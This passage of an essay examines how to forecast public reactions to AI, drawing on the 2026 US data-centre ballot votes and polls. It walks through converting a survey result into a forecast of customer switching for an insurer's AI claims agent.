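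Rahwan and colleagues recommend working with people who run pre-mortems, exercises in which participants imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. The insurer could ask handlers, customers and a language model to do this separately for the claims agent. It would be wise to have strangers rate how plausible each idea is right away, without knowing who wrote it. Otherwise, if one of 300 ideas came true, its author would seem to have unusual foresight, even if the idea was a lucky guess.

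### The revolt against data centres

American opposition to data centres is a good test of foresight about AI, because people asked how they would feel about a chatbot would be unlikely to think of it. As people and companies used more AI, developers built more data centres. People living nearby worried about electricity bills and water, and politicians took up their complaints.

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, and Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, count 41 measures, while Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counts 47. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, also gives 47, but for the whole year up to November 13. On every count, all but one measure went against data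 centres.

Opinion had been very different only 20 months earlier. The table combines polls from Change Research (2026), three Heatmap Pro polls described in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), and an NBC News exit poll. Heatmap Pro used the same wording each time, but the three organisations asked different questions, so small differences between their results mean little.

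| Date | Pollster | Would oppose a data centre locally |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Change Research | 26% |
| August 2025 | Heatmap Pro | 42% |
| December 2025 | Change Research | 52% |
| February 2026 | Heatmap Pro | 51% |
| April 2026 | Change Research | 65% |
| August 2026 | Heatmap Pro | About 75% |
| November 2026 | NBC News | 76% |

Pollsters were asking about data centres by March 2025, when 51% of voters supported building them locally. Although this was the right question, a developer who relied on the answers would have wrongly expected a welcome, because opinion later changed.

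Researchers who ran experiments on reactions to AI had mostly studied topics other than data centres, such as driverless cars, robot bosses, medical advice and lost jobs. In November 2026, *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) still described research on public opinion about data centres as limited. According to the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the data centre industry had assumed that public opinion was not a critical resource in the way that land, water and electricity are. Public opposition has since stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects.

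An early sign was the rise in data centre closures from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, according to a Heatmap News count cited by Caltech. By then, even a crude forecast from the polls would have worked quite well. A straight line through Change Research's two figures for 2025 reaches 84% opposition in November 2026, compared with 76% in the exit poll. But the same line passes 100% six months later, so this is not a method to recommend.

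The wording of a survey could also have hidden the problem. Lundry reports a poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, while 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Researchers who asked only about the country would have missed the conflict. In ballot votes, the side favouring restrictions averaged 81% when the question was simply whether people wanted data centres, and 51% when the measure set out a general procedure without mentioning them. Different towns voted on different measures, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

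Observers still disagree about why people objected. Lundry thinks the vote was about the cost of living. In a poll he cites, which OpenAI paid for, higher electricity bills were the most common worry, at 23%, compared with 15% for harms from AI. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which people cared more about what a data centre would do to life in their community than about electricity prices. If the cause is this hard to identify afterwards, a researcher in 2024 would have struggled to build the right one into a simulation.

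The issue's effect on votes for candidates is also unclear. The OpenAI-funded poll asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced them, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes.

Ballot measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, as in Wilmington, Ohio, where residents collected signatures to force a vote. The local landslides are therefore a poor estimate of national opinion, but the exit poll covered voters around the country and also found strong opposition.

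Governments had begun to react before election day. Stanciuc reports that Texas governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data centre permits. He still lost to an opponent who promised a moratorium. According to Goldman Sachs, states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes similar stances among the Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. Reactions to AI may therefore affect how fast companies can expand it, but most studies of those reactions take the pace of expansion as given.

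### What is close enough to study?

Rahwan and colleagues suggest that experimenters choose technologies that meet three conditions. The technology should already exist at least as a small prototype, which is level 4 on NASA's nine-level scale of technology readiness. Its effects should appear soon, ideally within the time an experiment can cover. It should also change society moderately, as credit cards, text messages and in-vitro fertilisation did, rather than remake it as electricity did.

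Embryo screening illustrates the limit on how far ahead researchers can predict with these methods. An experiment can measure whether people accept parents choosing an embryo for its traits. It would be much harder to find out whether, decades later, people with a trait that parents usually reject will face more stigma.

These limits are sensible, but they exclude many of the second-order effects that the method was supposed to predict. Rahwan and colleagues say of their own examples that moderate inventions can have large unintended consequences. Those consequences often take years to develop, which leaves only the ones that a group of people can produce in hours or weeks. One of their examples is automated lie detection, which might make people more willing to accuse each other of lying. The insurer could similarly test whether customers exaggerate their claims more after learning that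 others have got away with it.

Data centres would have met all three limits. They were an established technology, opposition to them grew within two years, and the change was moderate compared with the arrival of electricity. Researchers can use the limits to reject bad topics, but not to come up with good ones.

A stronger objection is that they steer researchers away from the most important cases. An AI that could do most office work would matter far more than one that handles insurance claims, and even rough evidence about how people would respond to it might be more useful than precise evidence about the claims agent. Waiting for a prototype is also risky when a company can offer new software to millions of people soon after building it.

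Rahwan and colleagues agree that researchers should study AI, which they expect to have very strong and possibly revolutionary effects. They propose breaking it into narrower applications, such as self-driving cars or medical triage, that people can realistically imagine and experimenters can simulate.

This makes the experiments possible, but their results may not hold when combined. Suppose a study of claims handlers finds that most would accept redundancy calmly because they expect to find other office work. Similar studies of bookkeepers, paralegals and travel agents could find the same. Each study could be right if AI agents replaced only that occupation, but all of them would be wrong if AI agents replaced all these occupations at once, because the other office work would have gone too.

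Researchers can partly address this by varying the background. Half of the handlers would read that only their own insurer is buying an agent, and the other half would read that most offices in town are buying one. If the second group reacts much more strongly, the narrow studies have been missing something important. But that group would have to imagine a town unlike any they have lived in, and the narrower applications were meant to avoid that difficulty.

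### Studies that change what they predict

A study can also affect the reaction it describes. After the music market experiment, Salganik and Watts tested an extreme version of this in *Leading the Herd Astray* by reversing the songs' true popularity and showing the false figures to 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

In the invented example of appeals against the claims agent, the newspaper story that raised the appeal rate from 18% to 77% could have been a report of the insurer's own research. If a survey had found that 30% of customers were ready to appeal, the rest would have learned from the story that appealing was normal.

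A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If the insurer learns from a study that customers will be furious about automated refusals, and has a person make every refusal instead, that reaction won't happen. Someone who later compares the forecast with events will conclude the study was wrong. Rahwan and colleagues want early studies to guide the development and regulation of technology, so some of the most useful predictions ought to fail in this way.

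Rahwan and colleagues also worry that the people who use such research will fixate on its numbers and overlook the uncertainty around them. A precise figure in a headline would probably influence other people's behaviour more than a wide range in an appendix.

The insurer can make its forecasts easier to judge by stating what each one assumes. For example, it might predict that 40% of customers will appeal if the agent refuses claims without human review. If the insurer then adds human review, the forecast can't be checked, but it hasn't been proved wrong. The insurer could also measure how its own research affects the outcome by sending the forecast to a random half of its branches before launch, then checking whether they handle refusals differently and get fewer appeals than the rest.

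## How can a study's result be turned into a forecast?

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of an insurer's home policyholders say they would switch to another company if an AI agent decided claims (an invented figure, unrelated to the earlier 40% who would appeal). In a real survey of 1,500 American policyholders, almost 60% said they would rather change insurer than let AI review their claims (Howard and Swartz, 2021, *83% say "no way" to AI handling their home & auto insurance claims*). The survey was for Policygenius, which sells insurance.

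The insurer needs to know how many customers will actually leave. Estimating that from the study's result takes a lot of guesswork, but if the insurer writes down each guess, other people can see which ones matter and replace them.

### From 40% to 14%

The insurer should first define the outcome precisely enough that two people checking its records would get the same answer. In this case, the outcome is the share of home policyholders on launch day who have moved to another insurer 12 months later.

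Next, the forecast needs a base rate, the share of customers who would leave in an ordinary year. J.D. Power's *Signals Intelligence for Personal Lines Insurance* (2026) puts switching among American home insurance customers at 2.5% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 10% a year. It is easy to choose the wrong figure. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that 57% of car insurance customers shopped for a policy in 2025 and about 30% of those switched, which is 17% of all customers. J.D. Power's outlook for 2026 reports that 29% of insurance customers switched in 2025, but that figure probably counts only those who shopped. The 12-point difference is larger than the agent's whole effect in the forecast below.

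The next step is to discount for people who say they would switch but won't. In Sheeran's review of mostly health behaviour, about half of those who intended to act did so. If half of the 40% likewise look for another policy, that leaves 20%. In J.D. Power's figures, 7.1% of home customers shopped and 2.5% switched, so switching was about 35% as common as shopping. Applying that ratio to the 20% gives 7% who switch. One in ten of these people would have left anyway, so the agent adds 6.3 percentage points.

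This follow-through rate of 17.5% could easily be wrong. It may be too low, because most people who shop for insurance want a better price and stay if they don't find one, whereas someone who objects to the agent might pay more to get away from it. Or it may be too high, because Sheeran's participants intended to do something they already understood, while these customers are reacting to one sentence in a survey.

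The insurer may also launch a different agent from the one in the survey. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) argues that public programmes can disappoint at scale because officials choose a different programme from the one the evidence favours, often for the sake of outcomes the study didn't emphasise. An insurer's board might similarly require a person to approve every refusal because its lawyers want that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance the agent decides alone, as in the survey, and that an agent whose refusals need human approval would add only one point to switching.

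Let $b$ be the base rate, $s$ the share who say they would switch, $d$ the follow-through rate, $p$ the chance that the agent resembles the one in the survey, and $e$ the extra switching if it doesn't. The forecast is

$$b + p\,s\,d\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,e = 10 + 0.6 \times 6.3 + 0.4 \times 1 \approx 14.2\%$$

An outsider, such as a rival insurer, can use this average. The insurer itself should be careful with it, because it decides which agent to launch. It can choose an agent that decides alone, with 16.3% of customers switching, or one whose refusals a person must approve, with 11% switching. If the agent's savings would cover the loss of five extra customers in every hundred (an invented figure), an insurer judging by the average of 4.2 extra points would go ahead, but it would lose money if it launched the agent that decides alone.

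### How far the answer moves

The table changes one input at a time. The central base rate and follow-through rate come from the figures above, and every other input is invented.

| Input | Central value | Forecast with a lower value | Forecast with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who say they would switch | 40% | 12.3% (if 20%) | 16.1% (if 60%) |
| Follow-through rate | 17.5% | 12.6% (if 10%) | 21.2% (if 50%) |
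| Chance that the agent decides alone | 60% | 12.6% (if 30%) | 15.8% (if 90%) |
| Base rate | 10% | 12.3% (if 8%) | 16.1% (if 12%) |

The forecast depends most on the follow-through rate, which the survey doesn't measure. With 1,000 respondents, the survey's margin of error on the 40% is about three percentage points, which changes the forecast by only 0.3 points. A larger sample would therefore barely improve the forecast. The insurer would do better to spend the money finding out what share of the customers who said they would leave over earlier changes actually left.

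The forecast is about 12% if the follow-through rate and the chance that the agent decides alone are both at their low values, and 26% if both are at their high values. This range still assumes that society stays as it is and that other insurers don't buy agents too. If they all do, an unhappy customer can't switch to an insurer without one. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) describes a similar problem with trials that change one person's use of social media, which can't show what would happen if everybody's use changed at once.

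Switching could also rise far above 26%. In 2016, after the American bank Wells Fargo admitted to opening fake accounts, a consultancy surveyed the bank's customers. CNNMoney (2016) reports that only 3% said the scandal had affected them, but 14% said they had already decided to change banks and 30% said they were exploring it. These figures also measure what people said, not whether they left, but they show that people can turn against a company over something that happened to others. One widely reported wrong refusal might turn customers against the insurer in the same way.

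There is no formula for how much to widen the range for such events. The insurer might choose 8% to 35% (invented figures) as an 80% range, meaning that about one in five such ranges should miss the actual result; if hardly any do, its ranges are too wide.

The insurer should also write down in advance what would change its forecast. If a new law requires a person to approve every refusal, the forecast falls to 11%. Suppose the insurer tries the agent in one region and 5% of customers there leave in three months, twice the usual rate (invented figures). At that pace about 20% would leave in a year, which implies a follow-through rate of about 28%. The insurer should raise its estimate, but perhaps not all the way to 28%, since the customers who most dislike the agent will probably leave first.

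### Effects that shrink at scale

The same calculation can be used to forecast the effect of a remedy. In an invented example, a letter promising customers a human contact cuts the share who say they would switch from 40% to 30%. The forecast then falls from 14.2% to 13.2%, so a ten-point drop in the survey predicts a one-point drop in actual switching.

Effects often shrink even between one trial of real behaviour and another. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudges published in academic journals with 126 trials that included every one run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. The published nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the government ones.

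DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse. In their 2020 working paper, the median academic treatment group had 484 people, enough to reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more, while the median government group had 10,006, enough to detect effects as small as 0.8 points. A small trial usually needs a large effect, or some luck, to get a statistically significant result. They estimated that trials without a significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published.

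Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government teams mostly sent letters and emails. The World Bank describes a similar pattern in more than 600 papers on development programmes, where larger studies found smaller effects and programmes run by governments did less well than those run by academics or charities.

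Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Nudges*, examined 123 trials and found a gap of 5.7 points between academic and government nudges. The gap fell to 3.0 points after they adjusted for how willing people already were to act and how broadly each trial measured the outcome. These two factors may also explain part of the gap, but the trials differed in many other ways, so this comparison alone is only suggestive.

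They had better evidence from a trial of text reminders to get a COVID-19 vaccine, sent to patients of UCLA Health, a Californian healthcare provider. Within four weeks, the reminders raised the share of patients vaccinated at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points. When Saccardo and colleagues counted vaccinations anywhere in California, the increase was 1.0 point, and after eight weeks it was 0.5, which could be chance. Much of the apparent effect came from people who would have been vaccinated anyway, somewhere else or a little later. An insurer could be misled in the same way if it counted calls to cancel in the month after its letter. Some customers may wait and let the policy lapse at renewal, which is why the outcome above covers 12 months and every way of moving to another insurer.

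Selective publication distorts a collection of published studies, so the roughly sixfold gap between 8.7 and 1.4 is not a reason to divide every experimental result by six. An insurer that runs one study and accepts the result, whatever it is, has not selected anything. But if it tests 20 letters and keeps the one with the best result, it has introduced the same kind of selection, and the winning letter probably did well partly by luck. The insurer should test that letter again on new people and use the second result.

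### Designing the study with the forecast in mind

Many evaluations test whether something works in one setting but overlook how it might work elsewhere, according to *A Practical Guide to Designing Scalable Evaluations* (2026) by IPA, a research organisation that tests anti-poverty programmes. A study of the claims agent has the same fault if it describes only one future.

It is safer to vary the features that are still undecided, such as price. The accountancy and consulting firm KPMG (2026) surveyed 2,000 British adults and found that 36% would accept fully automated insurance claims in return for lower premiums. Among people aged 18 to 24, 66% would pay more for a policy that guaranteed greater human involvement, compared with 31% of those over 65. An insurer that assumed young customers would accept automation most readily might have left human contact out of its study.

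The social setting should vary too, including how many other insurers use agents. When the agent is ready, the insurer can look up the answers from the version closest to what has happened. Each version gets fewer readers, which makes its results less precise, but the table above shows that sampling error was not the main problem.

Attitudes also change quickly enough that basing a forecast on one survey is risky. Insurity's *Consumer Support for AI in P&C Insurance Nearly Doubles in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought it a good idea for their insurer to use AI rose from 20% to 39% in a year. The share who said they were less likely to buy from an insurer that publicly used AI fell from 44% to 36%. Insurity sells software to insurers, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Opinion could shift again, because few customers have direct experience of AI in insurance.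 J.D. Power's *AI Begins to Wield Significant Influence on Consumers’ Auto and Home Insurance* (2026) found that 87% of insurance customers were not using AI to process claims.

The insurer should therefore repeat its study as the agent's design develops. Each time, a random half of the participants should read the original description and the rest an updated one. Changes in the first half's answers over the years would show how the public has changed, and the difference between the two halves' answers would show how much the new design matters. If everybody read the new description, the insurer couldn't separate the effect of the design from changes in the public.

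Before launch, it should register its forecast somewhere it can't edit later, as the Baltimore researchers did with their simulated answers. The record should include the central figure, the range and the definition of the outcome. Otherwise somebody will be tempted, a year later, to choose whichever definition of switching makes the forecast look best. A registered probability, such as a 30% chance that more than 20% of customers leave (an invented example), can also be graded with a Brier score.

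A second method helps only if it is likely to go wrong in a different way. Two surveys will both miss the difference between what people say and what they do, and two language models may have learned from much the same text. It is better to pair the survey with a forecast from people who have watched customers leave before. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect of the government nudges, which was 1.4 points. The median guess was 4 points overall but 1.95 among those who ran nudges for a living. If the survey-based forecast is 14% and the retention team predicts 22% (an invented figure), the insurer should find out why they differ before averaging them. The team may know of a rival that is about to advertise human handlers.

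### Decisions that don't need the level

A range of 8% to 35% is too wide to set next year's budget, but the insurer can use the study to choose between policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human approval of refusals cuts stated switching by ten percentage points and a small discount cuts it by four. If the same follow-through rate applies to both, human approval prevents more switching whether that rate is 10% or 50%. The ranking could be wrong if the follow-through rates differ, and they might, because a discount appears on every bill while most customers will never have a claim for a person to review. The discount's rate would have to be two and a half times as high for it to prevent as much switching as human approval.

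The insurer can also use the study to choose what to monitor after launch. If most participants who say they would switch also say they would first ask for a human, a rise in such requests would be a warning months before the renewal figures arrive. The insurer can decide now how large a rise would make it pause the launch.

Participants' explanations may be more useful than the percentages. A customer might say that she is deaf and can't use an agent that telephones, or that her elderly father would accept any refusal from a machine because he wouldn't know he could dispute it. The insurer can start fixing such problems before it knows how many customers have them.
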